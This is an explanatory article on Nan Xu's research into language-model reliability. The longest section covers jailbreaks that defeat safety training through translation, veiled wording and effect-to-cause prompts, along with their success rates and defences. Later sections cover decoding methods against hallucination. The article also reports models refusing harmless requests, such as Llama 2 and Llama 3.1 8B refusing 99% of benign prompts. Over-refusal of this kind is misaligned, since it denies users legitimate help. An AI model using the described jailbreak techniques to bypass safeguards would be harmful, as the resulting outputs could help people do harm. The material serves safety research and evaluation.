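# Nan Xu's research on the robustness and reliability of language models

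## Career, collaborators and published work

Nan Xu is a computer scientist who studies how large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail and how to make them more reliable. Xu received a doctorate from the University of Southern California (USC) in 2025 and was a research scientist at Google DeepMind by July 2026.

Xu's papers, all co-written, argue for three positions about finished language models in use. The first is that complicated prompts can defeat the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The second is that developers can reduce false or incoherent output by changing how the software picks words, without retraining the model. The third is that the simple counting mistakes language models became notorious for come from answering without reasoning first, rather than from a defect that pretraining makes permanent.

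### How a language model writes, refuses and errs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next token. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, the software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

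Decoding is the procedure that picks each token from the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "Paris" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "Lyon" one time in five. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same in both cases. Inference-time methods likewise leave the weights unchanged and instead change the prompt or the decoding while a trained model is in use.

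A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which typically rewards the model for refusing examples of harmful requests. This makes refusals more likely, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier about, say, explosives, or guarantee that the model will refuse harmful prompts unlike the training examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse.

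A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. Part of the cause is that language models are trained to produce probable text, and a false sentence can be very probable. Hallucinations are often triggered by false premises, which are untrue assumptions in a user's question. Cohen (2023), in *USC @ EMNLP 2023*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, "known for its famous pyramids". A good reply points out that the pyramids are in Egypt. Incoherence is a separate fault because a passage can repeat itself or wander off its subject without saying anything false.

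### From traffic lights to language models

Xu studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, earning a bachelor's degree in 2015 and a master's in 2019 with Yanmin Zhu and Yanyan Shen as advisers. Between those degrees, Xu earned another master's from the Technical University of Berlin in 2017 and spent more than a year as a software engineering intern at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, also in Berlin.

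Xu's early research was in areas other than language. With Zhenhui Li and others, Xu applied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error guided by a reward, to the timing of traffic signals. The best example is CoLight (2019), which trains the signals across a road network to cooperate. Xu and Hua Wei are its joint first authors. Other papers, on health data, covered early detection of Alzheimer's disease, treatment recommendation, and the fairness of models built on hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database.

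Xu held a graduate fellowship at USC from 2019 and moved to working on text during an internship at Amazon in the summer of 2020. In the internship project, Xu and four co-authors applied differential privacy to written text. This technique adds calibrated random noise so that published data reveal little about any one person. The paper won the best paper award at the FLAIRS conference in 2021. According to Xu's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, the same five people also wrote a 2020 preprint on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. The preprint is an early example of the theme that later dominates Xu's work.

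Xu then interned at Tencent AI Lab in 2022, working on CEO, a system that sorts the events described in a body of text into a hierarchy of types without starting from a fixed list. In 2024 Xu interned at Microsoft Research, with Sheng Zhang and Hoifung Poon as mentors, and worked on models that read images as well as text.

Xu defended the doctoral thesis, listed on LUKA Group's *Dissertations* page as "Building trustworthy LLMs: ensuring inference-time coherence and factuality", on 26 June 2025. The advisers were Muhao Chen and Xuezhe Ma, according to the Information Sciences Institute, a research centre at USC. Coherence and factuality are also the subjects of Look-back Decoding, which won an outstanding paper award at the EMNLP conference in 2023, and of DecoPrompt, a method for questions with false premises. The thesis focuses mainly on making ordinary output more reliable. Jailbreaks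 are not in its title, although Xu had co-authored two papers on them by then and lists defence against them among current research interests.

### Collaborators

Xu's two advisers worked on roughly separate halves of the research. Chen, who leads the LUKA Group, co-wrote both jailbreak papers, the studies of image-reading models, and the paper on Monotonic Paraphrasing, a method that rewrites a prompt into wording to which the model assigns a higher probability. Ma co-wrote Look-back Decoding, DecoPrompt and the paper on counting letters. As of 2024, Ma was a research assistant professor at USC and a lead scientist at its Information Sciences Institute, and held a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, according to the institute's *ISI Directory*.

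Xu wrote *DecoPrompt* (2024) and the counting paper with only one co-author, Ma, and is named first on both. These papers are therefore the best guide to what Xu personally thinks. The jailbreak papers are much more of a group effort.

Apart from Chen, Xu's most frequent co-author is Fei Wang, another of Chen's doctoral students at USC, who later joined Google Research according to LUKA Group's *Muhao Chen* page. Wang worked with Xu on entity typing in 2022, the Cognitive Overload jailbreak paper, Monotonic Paraphrasing and all three image papers described below. Wang's 2025 dissertation was about making language models robust and controllable, so the two worked on related problems for years.

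Bangzheng Li worked on the entity-typing study and on Cognitive Overload, which presents the main argument about complicated prompts. Ben Zhou also worked on Cognitive Overload. Chaowei Xiao is the only one of the three who worked on both jailbreak papers, Cognitive Overload and AutoDAN. Xiao is listed last on AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts automatically, and also worked on MuirBench, a test for image-reading models.

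### Shortcuts, images and code

Several papers fall outside the three positions but show the same habit of asking whether a model gets its answers for the right reasons.

In 2022 Xu, Wang, Li and two colleagues set out to diagnose and reduce spurious correlations in entity-typing models, which label what kind of thing a name refers to. A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right. For example, "Washington" refers to a government in "Washington rejected the treaty", but a model may label it as a place if the name mostly refers to a city in its training data. A model that relies on such a pattern can score well until the pattern no longer holds.

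Models that read images can fail in a similar way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so that the preferred answer becomes relatively more probable. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained this way on questions about pictures can overlook the picture and favor the kind of text people like, whatever the image shows. They added a preference over images to the training goal to discourage the model from ignoring the picture.

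They also fixed a weakness in DPO. Because DPO compares two answers, its training objective can improve even when both become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls further. The researchers added an anchor that requires a positive reward for the preferred answer. The combination improved performance on two models and three benchmarks, most clearly by reducing hallucination. Xu has thus worked on reducing false statements both through retraining, as in mDPO, and at inference time.

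*From Introspection to Best Practices* (2025), which Xu wrote with Wang, Zhang, Poon and Chen, is about in-context demonstrations, the worked examples that a user places in a prompt to show a model how to respond. The researchers used demonstrations that pair an image with text, altered one or the other, and measured the effect. Whether the image or the text mattered more varied by task, so they recommend choosing demonstrations according to which matters more for the task at hand. They also found that models may follow a pattern in the demonstrations even when it contradicts what the models learned in pretraining. This is useful for unusual tasks, but it also means that a few bad examples in a prompt could outweigh sound training.

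MuirBench (2025) tests whether models can answer questions that depend on several images at once. It has 21 authors, Xu among them.

The newest paper, *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models that write working programs also follow a user's other instructions. Xu is the fifth of twelve authors, listed with Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at ICML in 2026. The team took 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems from existing benchmarks and added five instructions to each from a set of 30. A typical instruction limits the length of a line or the number of branches in a function, and a program checks whether each one is followed. The team tested 31 models.

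A model got credit for a task only if it followed all five instructions. The best model did this on 46.75% of the everyday tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems. These scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that followed each instruction 86% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all five on only about 47% of tasks. The researchers also removed instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, already followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness, so the remaining ones tend to be harder.

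The cost to correctness is the more surprising result, because none of the instructions ask for the program to do anything different. Zhong and colleagues measured it as

FRₖ = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀

where S₀ is the score on the original task and Sₖ the score after adding k instructions. On the everyday tasks the average loss rose from 2.48% with one instruction to 5.76% with five when all of them came in a single prompt. When they arrived one at a time, as in a conversation, it rose from 3.18% to 9.31%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 50.35, five successive instructions meant a loss of about two and a half points.

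Claude 4 Opus was an exception to the decline, scoring slightly higher on the everyday tasks with five instructions in one prompt than with none. The models date from around the middle of 2025 and are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The case for measuring both correctness and instruction following is less dated. On LMArena, a site where people vote between rival models' answers, a score combining the two matched the votes on coding questions better than either did alone.

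SWE-IF addresses a milder version of the concern behind the jailbreak papers, that a model becomes less dependable as a prompt gives it more to handle at once. It does not involve harmful requests.

### Other people named Nan Xu

Other researchers share Nan Xu's name. The dblp page is a disambiguation page that mixes Xu's papers with others on tyre sensors, tidal flats and cancer therapy. Papers by namesakes in artificial intelligence are harder to rule out. MMA-Diffusion (2024), an attack on image generators, and ChartMind (2025), a test of how well models read charts, would both fit Xu's interests, but neither is on Xu's own publication list.

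A 2025 paper on prompting strategies is even easier to attribute to Xu by mistake. Yexiang Liu, someone named Nan Xu and four colleagues found that complicated prompting strategies fall behind simple chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, once a system samples many answers and takes a majority vote. The finding seems to support Xu's view of counting errors, and the ACL Anthology's author page for *Nan Xu* lists the paper with the counting paper. It is also missing from Xu's list. One co-author, Zekun Li, shares a name with an author of MuirBench, but the other four co-authors appear on none of the papers Xu lists.

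The list omits Semantic-Clipping and MetaScale, two 2025 preprints whose authors include Chen, Wang and other regular collaborators of Xu's. It also omits SWE-IF. Xu is identified as an author of that paper based on the Google DeepMind affiliation and an earlier collaboration with its last-named author, Jiao Sun, on a 2023 study of how well language models follow constraints on what they write.

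## Whether complicated prompts defeat safety training

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cognitive Overload* that a safety-trained model may answer a harmful request when the prompt around it is harder to process. They took the idea from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. It holds that people learn and reason worse when a task exceeds their limited working memory. Xu and colleagues suggested that a complex prompt can similarly overload a language model, so that it carries out the task and fails to detect the harm.

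Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt. The first puts the harmful request in a language other than English, sometimes after an exchange in a different language. The second uses veiled wording, replacing the words that would reveal the harmful request with milder terms. The third, called effect-to-cause, has the model reason back from an outcome to its possible causes, in a task where a full answer would include harmful advice. All three can be entered in an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's weights. The paper was published in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024.

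### What the experiments found

The harmful requests came from two existing sets. AdvBench has 520 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and MasterKey has 55 questions on topics that chatbot companies prohibit. The researchers put them to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and to five families of smaller open models: Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM, Guanaco and MPT. They then calculated the attack success rate:

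ASR = (requests whose reply contains no listed refusal phrase) / (all requests)

The list includes phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot".

Effect-to-cause prompts produced the most striking results. They raised the success rate on AdvBench from 0.0% to 88.3% (459 of the 520 requests) for ChatGPT and from 0.2% to 43.5% for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.0% to 5.0% for the smaller Llama 2 7B.

ChatGPT and Llama 2 matter most here because they were the only models in the study whose developers had used both human feedback and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Xu and colleagues class Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco as having no safety alignment. Vicuna 13B went from answering 0.8% of the requests to answering 68.1%, but it had little safety training for the prompt to defeat. One version of MPT answered 93.1% of the requests when asked plainly.

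Veiled wording had a smaller effect, with success rates of 32.3% on ChatGPT and about 20% on the two Llama 2 models. When requests were written in other languages, the success rate on ChatGPT, Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT tended to be higher for languages whose word order differed more from English. Llama 2's rate stayed low in every language.

### Does a missing refusal mean the attack worked?

Matching refusal phrases can misclassify replies in two ways. A garbled or irrelevant reply counts as a success if it contains no apology, while a reply that gives harmful advice and then warns that it is illegal counts as a refusal, because "illegal" is on the list of refusal phrases.

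Xu and colleagues acknowledged that off-topic replies can count as successes, and listed as a limitation that they did not consider the quality of replies. As a check, they scored ChatGPT's replies to translated requests with two preference models, which estimate how much people would like a reply. The scores were about as low as those for AdvBench's own examples of harmful replies. But preference models also give low scores to unhelpful text, so an irrelevant reply could score as badly as a dangerous one. The check also left out effect-to-cause prompts, so it did not cover the 88.3% figure.

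Later work suggests that phrase matching can badly overstate success with translated requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 AdvBench requests to three small models, including Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, in four languages with little text online. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, but the rate was 2.7% when another language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies the researchers reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

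Nguyen's team did not validate the grader against human judgments and used languages that Xu's team had not tested. Still, the grader did not reject everything, since prompts based on persuasion had a success rate of 52.7%.

Human labels support the same conclusion. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human judgments. One of its test sets contained 330 English replies to jailbreak prompts. None of the replies was an explicit refusal, but people had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks.

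The opposite error also occurs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, ran 30 kinds of jailbreak against five leading language models. Their safety classifier labelled 80.76% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.26% as safe. So at least a quarter were both refusals and unsafe, for example because the model declined but then gave harmful content. Phrase matching would probably miss many of these.

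Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the effect-to-cause results, since those prompts were in English. The jump on ChatGPT probably reflects a real failure to refuse, but it does not mean that 88.3% of the replies would have helped someone do harm.

The starting rates near zero need care as well. Xu's team used greedy decoding, so each request got only one reply. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each plain request, and their grader found at least one success for half of the requests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

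1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, so an attacker who keeps trying may not need a complicated prompt.

Low attack success rates can also be misleading. To find out why Llama 2 resisted translated requests, Xu and colleagues asked all the models to translate 520 harmless questions into French, some with a sensitive phrase inserted. Llama 2 refused far more often than the others, even without the phrase. The researchers concluded that the attacks' low success rate against it came from excessive caution.

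Zhang, Haowen Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. When they disguised requests with look-alike characters, the newer Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful ones and 99% of the harmless ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test using only harmful requests.

### How well defences worked

Xu and colleagues tested two defences and concluded that existing ones "can hardly mitigate" the problem. They likened each to a way people manage cognitive load. The first, in-context demonstrations, adds one or two harmful requests with suitable refusals to the prompt, as a teacher gives students worked examples. The second adds an instruction to watch for unsafe content, which they compared to closing one's eyes to shut out distractions.

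Success rates for effect-to-cause prompts on AdvBench, in percent:

| Model | No defence | One demonstration | Two demonstrations | Warning instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.3 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 50.2 | 51.2 | 35.5 | 74.1 |
| MPT 7B Chat | 45.2 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 37.4 |
| Guanaco 7B | 83.8 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.3 |

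The conclusion is too pessimistic about how well demonstrations protect the models with the most safety training. A single demonstration eliminated every counted attack success on Llama 2 13B and nearly halved the success rate on ChatGPT. On MasterKey, two demonstrations cut ChatGPT's rate from 84.4% to 27.2%. Demonstrations did little for Guanaco, possibly because it had no refusal training to build on.

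The case against the warning instruction is stronger. It helped ChatGPT somewhat but raised the rate on Llama 2 13B and made Vicuna much worse.

The demonstrations that produced the zeros for Llama 2 may also have made it refuse more harmless questions. It already tended to refuse such questions, and the researchers did not report whether it still answered them with the demonstrations in place. Filters that look for gibberish are unlikely to help either, because overload prompts read as fluent text, as do prompts from AutoDAN, the other jailbreak method Xu worked on.

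### Overload or thin coverage

The experiments show that some prompts get past safety training, but not that they do so by overloading the model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had offered another explanation four months earlier in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow requests in languages and styles in which it hasn't learned to refuse. They called this mismatched generalization, and gave translation and synonyms as examples. They also described competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse.

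Together, these ideas cover all three of Xu's prompt types. Xu and colleagues describe effect-to-cause reasoning as an objective that competes with safety. They say veiled wording works because some models detect harmful requests mainly from surface features such as particular words. Plain paraphrasing did not generally raise the success rate, but replacing the sensitive words did. A milder synonym hardly makes a sentence harder to process, so the weakness looks like a gap in what safety training covered.

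The study never measures cognitive load. Its closest test is an experiment with two-turn conversations that switch languages. When a harmful question in English followed a harmless exchange in another language, the models mostly refused. If switching languages overloads a model, it should have refused less often here too.

Some evidence does favor overload. Vicuna, Guanaco and the larger WizardLM answered the same harmful questions in other languages more often when an English exchange came first. Wei and colleagues also found that adding distracting instructions raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 44%. They labelled those replies by hand, so off-topic ones did not count as harmful. They attributed the increase to a format that safety training had not covered, but overload would explain it equally well.

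The overload account makes the results by model size hard to explain. A larger model should have more capacity to spare, yet effect-to-cause prompts worked far better on Llama 2 13B than on Llama 2 7B, and better on Vicuna 13B than on Vicuna 7B, though they worked less well on the larger Guanaco model than on the smaller one. Wei and colleagues also found that GPT-4 answered some complicated prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow. Thin coverage would predict that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they understand more kinds of request that their safety training never covered.

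The most direct evidence about languages comes from inside the models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most text online, but 43.9% in those with the least. In the latter group they refused 9.8% of harmless requests, so they were not refusing at random.

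The researchers then examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. A pattern learned from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the other languages, but the signal was weaker. Strengthening it restored many refusals, so in these cases the signal had been present but too weak to trigger a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) similarly reports that the internal signals for detecting harm and for refusing are distinct in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages.

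A defender of the overload account could reply that a weak signal is just what one would expect from a model under strain. A two-part experiment could settle the matter:

- **Vary the load.** Researchers would ask harmful questions in plain English, which safety training certainly covers, alongside harmless side tasks of increasing difficulty. They would measure load separately, by how far the same side tasks reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Overload predicts that refusals fall as load rises, and thin coverage predicts little change.
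- **Vary the coverage.** They would add refusal training in a neglected language while keeping the prompts just as demanding. Thin coverage predicts that refusals recover, and overload predicts that they mostly do not.

Both parts would need matched harmless requests and graders checked against human judgments.

Aziz and colleagues came close to testing the coverage explanation, though they did not retrain the models. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to calibrate a classifier that adjusts the model's activations as it writes. In the least-resourced languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. Because this improved refusals without making the prompts any easier, thin coverage in safety training is a better explanation than overload for translated requests, and probably for veiled wording.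 Competing objectives explain effect-to-cause prompts at least as well as overload does.

### Whether the findings hold for current models

Complicated prompts can still defeat safety training, but a fixed prompt of the kind Xu's team used is now less likely to work. Ma and colleagues found that fixed templates had limited success against the leading models of January 2026, but attacks that adapted over several turns remained effective. For every model, at least one of the 30 attacks succeeded on 94% or more of the harmful requests. In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the overload idea to six models that read images and reported an average success rate of 92%.

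Differences between languages also persist. Ma and colleagues found that, under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe replies 97% of the time in English but 3% of the time in Chinese, even though Chinese training text is plentiful. Yet when they asked the same five models to judge whether prompts in 17 languages were harmful, scores varied little between languages. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that models can recognize harm in a language and still fail to refuse.

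AI companies report better results. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests in seven languages were harmless when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds). On Anthropic's own website, 99.53% were harmless, and the model refused only 0.34% of harmless requests.

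The test used mostly direct requests rather than jailbreaks, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It therefore leaves out the languages where the gap is likely to be widest. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a study of Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, warns that speakers of the least-resourced languages may get systematically weaker protection.

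### The case for and against publishing

In their ethics statement, Xu and colleagues argue that publishing the method adds little harm, because they tested it only on standard benchmarks that had already been through ethical review. They hope that disclosing the risk will prompt others to find and fix similar weaknesses. The argument is strongest for translation, a technique that other researchers had already reported and that anyone can try.

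The ethics statement's argument is weaker for effect-to-cause prompts. The paper prints the wording of one, which anyone can reuse without technical skill and which, by the paper's own measure, worked on ChatGPT most of the time. The ethical review of the benchmarks covered the harmful questions, but not a new way of getting models to answer them. The statement also does not mention warning developers before publication.

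Wei and colleagues were more careful, sharing preliminary results with OpenAI and Anthropic before submitting their paper and describing their strongest attacks only in general terms. Xu's team could have done the same and kept nearly all of the argument, although the results would have been harder to reproduce.

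## Whether false and incoherent output can be reduced without retraining

A model's output can improve without retraining only if the model can already produce something better than it usually does. Xu helped develop two methods that rely on this. Look-back decoding changes how the software picks tokens, so that the text is less likely to repeat itself or drift off topic. DecoPrompt rewords a question so that a false premise in it is less likely to lead to a false answer.

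### How Look-back decoding works

Greedy decoding tends to fall into loops. In *Look-back Decoding for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the 2019 model GPT-2 XL the opening of an article about World Cup fan events, and greedy decoding kept repeating one sentence about the "FIFA Fan Fest". Sampling breaks such loops, but one unlikely token can take the text off topic, because the model continues from that token. Look-back is designed to avoid both problems by comparing the model's current prediction with its earlier ones.

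The comparison uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two predictions p and q, it sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it gave them the same probabilities at an earlier step, the divergence is 0. If the earlier probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is about 1.17, using natural logarithms.

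At each step t, Look-back finds the earlier step j whose prediction was closest:

KLₘᵢₙ(t) = minⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ₜ₎ KL( P(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) )

A value near zero means the model is predicting almost what it predicted before, which usually comes just before a repetition. The search covers only the last 128 tokens, so a phrase can still return later in a long text. What happens next depends on a threshold, α:

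1. If the value is above α, the software takes the most probable token, as greedy decoding would.
2. If the value is at or below α, the software keeps the k most probable tokens as candidates (5, 8 or 10 in the experiments) and excludes the rest.
3. It tries out each candidate by adding it to the text and running the model one step further. It then measures the divergence between the new prediction and the closest one from the user's opening text. A large divergence is a sign of topic drift.
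4. It draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is that divergence. A candidate with a divergence of 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to win as one with a divergence of 2.

Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the most probable token among the candidates, because a low value does not always mean that a bad repetition is coming. Look-back therefore makes repetition less likely without forbidding it.

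### How well Look-back worked

The researchers compared Look-back with four other decoding methods by having GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B continue Wikipedia articles and write stories from prompts posted on Reddit. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. Typical decoding and η-sampling restrict the set in other ways. Contrastive search penalizes tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens.

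The two most important automatic scores are MAUVE, which estimates how closely a body of generated text resembles human writing, and the coherence score, which measures how similar in meaning a continuation is to the text it continues. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | MAUVE, Look-back | MAUVE, best rival | Coherence, Look-back | Coherence, best rival | Coherence, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
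| GPT-2 XL, articles | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| OPT-6.7B, articles | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| OPT-6.7B, stories | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The coherence score favors Look-back almost by design, since the method picks tokens that keep the text close to its opening. On stories, Look-back scored far above the human writers, probably because it stuck too closely to the prompt.

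The MAUVE gains on articles are more convincing, although the researchers tuned Look-back for MAUVE and left the three sampling methods at fixed settings. They also tested a version of Look-back that chose among the candidates at random. On articles written by OPT-6.7B, its MAUVE score was 0.60, below all three sampling methods, so most of the gain seems to come from the comparison with the opening text.

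Three people then compared Look-back with contrastive search on 50 article openings for each model. They preferred Look-back for coherence 57% to 27% on GPT-2 XL and 53% to 31% on OPT-6.7B, and rated the rest equal. For fluency, they preferred it 46% to 27% and 38% to 25%. The paper describes all four results as significant, but the p-value for fluency on OPT-6.7B is 0.0508, just above the usual 5% threshold. Contrastive search had the lowest MAUVE score of the four rivals on OPT-6.7B articles, so the judges did not compare Look-back with its strongest rival on that model.

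Look-back does not make the text true. In the opening of one of the paper's examples, a team developed a racing game in eight months, but in Look-back's continuation the work took nearly two years. Xu and colleagues present the passage as a success because it stays on the subject. They mention preventing hallucination only as a possible future use of the idea.

### DecoPrompt and false premises

DecoPrompt addresses factuality directly. Xu and Ma tested the model only on facts it got right when asked plainly, so that ignorance could not explain its mistakes. When asked who invented the "ZeroGravity Boot", Llama 2 13B replied that there was no such thing. But when a prompt stated that Alexander Whitley had invented it and asked for more information, the model described Whitley as a renowned inventor.

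The method has three steps. A program produces several paraphrases of the question, the model that will answer it computes the prompt entropy of each version, and the version with the lowest entropy becomes the prompt. For a prompt s of m tokens,

H(s) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how unlikely one token is under the model, and dividing by m keeps longer versions from scoring worse just for their length. If a model gave the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the prompt entropy would be about 1.04.

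In the ZeroGravity Boot example, the model gave a false answer when the prompt said that Whitley "holds the distinctive identity of" the boot's inventor. That wording scored 0.682. Another version called Whitley "known far and wide for being" the inventor and scored 0.673, so DecoPrompt would choose it. Given that version, the model correctly replied that it had no record of Whitley inventing such a boot. The gap between the two scores was 0.009, and the scores appear to be rescaled for display so that 0.5 is the lowest possible value.

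Xu and Ma tested DecoPrompt on two sets of 1,000 questions. The first, Fictitious, combines 100 invented people and their supposed achievements with ten fixed sentence templates, and DecoPrompt picks among the templates. The second, Authorship, credits 100 real books to the wrong celebrities, and another model, Mistral 7B, generates the paraphrases.

Share of answers counted as hallucinations, in percent:

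| Model | Fictitious, original | Fictitious, DecoPrompt | Authorship, original | Authorship, DecoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.7 | 11.1 | 49.0 | 45.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.0 | 55.6 | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 38.1 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 |

The drop for Vicuna 13B on Fictitious is large. The original figure averages over all ten templates, which is the result expected from choosing a template at random, so DecoPrompt clearly beat chance in this case. The other gains are smaller. With one wording chosen for each of the 100 invented people, a percentage point is about one answer, so Llama 2 13B improved by about four answers.

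The scoring is too rough to confirm differences that small. On Fictitious, a program counted an answer as a hallucination unless it contained a phrase such as "no record of". On Authorship, an answer had to name the true author, so a reply that only denied the celebrity's authorship counted as a hallucination. The automatic labels matched human judgments on 84% of sampled Fictitious answers and 92% of sampled Authorship answers.

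Both sets also consist entirely of false-premise questions. A prompt that makes a model more likely to object might lead it to dispute true statements too. Xu and Ma mention earlier work in which telling models to check for false premises made their answers to ordinary questions worse, but they did not test whether DecoPrompt has the same effect.

### Whether the method transfers between models

Calculating prompt entropy requires the probabilities a model assigns to the prompt, which companies often do not reveal. Xu and Ma therefore proposed using a small open model to choose the wording and a larger or closed model to answer. They reported that DecoPrompt works when split between models this way.

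The reported figures offer little support for using a different model to compute the entropy. Vicuna 13B's hallucination rate on Fictitious fell from 38.1% to 10.0% when it computed the entropy itself, but only to between 36.3% and 37.6% when another model did. The average reduction was 12.9 percentage points when each model computed the entropy itself and 1.4 points across all twelve pairings of different models. In one of those pairings, the rate rose from 14.7% to 15.0%.

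The test should also have been easy, because the Vicuna models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and all four models are therefore closely related. Transfer to a closed model from another company would probably be harder.

### Whether low entropy causes better answers

Xu and Ma grouped their questions by prompt entropy and found that hallucinations became more common as it rose, in all four models. This is only a correlation, and rewording a prompt can change its content as well as its entropy. In their second worked example, both versions of the prompt credit the actress Monica Barbaro with a novel she did not write. The higher-entropy version introduces her through her birth date and an early interest in performing, while the lower-entropy one calls her an actress known for a television role. The model may have caught the error in the lower-entropy version because that description made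 her authorship less plausible.

The average also includes the words around the false claim, so padding a prompt with predictable phrases lowers its entropy without changing the claim. A false claim to which the model assigns high probability also lowers the entropy, and is probably harder to catch.

The poor transfer is some evidence for a causal link. If DecoPrompt merely selected clearer sentences, those selected using a related model should have helped almost as much. But with only ten templates, the one selected for a model could also have suited it by chance, and Xu and Ma do not report results for each template.

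A related method comes closer to a direct test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, with Xu as third author, rewrote prompts for ordinary classification tasks. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the prompt entropy, so lowering one lowers the other. DecoPrompt chooses among finished paraphrases, whereas Monotonic Paraphrasing steers the rewriting as it happens. Its simpler version picks each token x to maximize

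α log P_target(x) + (1 − α) log P_paraphrase(x)

The first term favors wording that is familiar to the model that will do the task, and the second keeps the original meaning. (This α is a weight and has nothing to do with Look-back's threshold.)

The better of the method's two versions raised accuracy in 10 of 14 combinations of model and task. With α at 0.5, the simpler version raised accuracy by an average of 2.64 percentage points on Mistral 7B and 1.85 on Starling 7B. The Starling gain came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where accuracy rose by 14 points. Average accuracy on the other six tasks fell slightly.

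The researchers then varied α on Mistral 7B. On a news classification task, raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered perplexity from 12.3 to 7.5 and increased accuracy from 85.0% to 90.9%. At 0.7, perplexity fell to 3.8, but accuracy also fell, to 54.5%. Accuracy dropped on all seven tasks at that setting because the rewritten prompts had become nonsense. In one example, a request to judge the sentiment of a passage became a request for the remainder when 101 is divided by 10.

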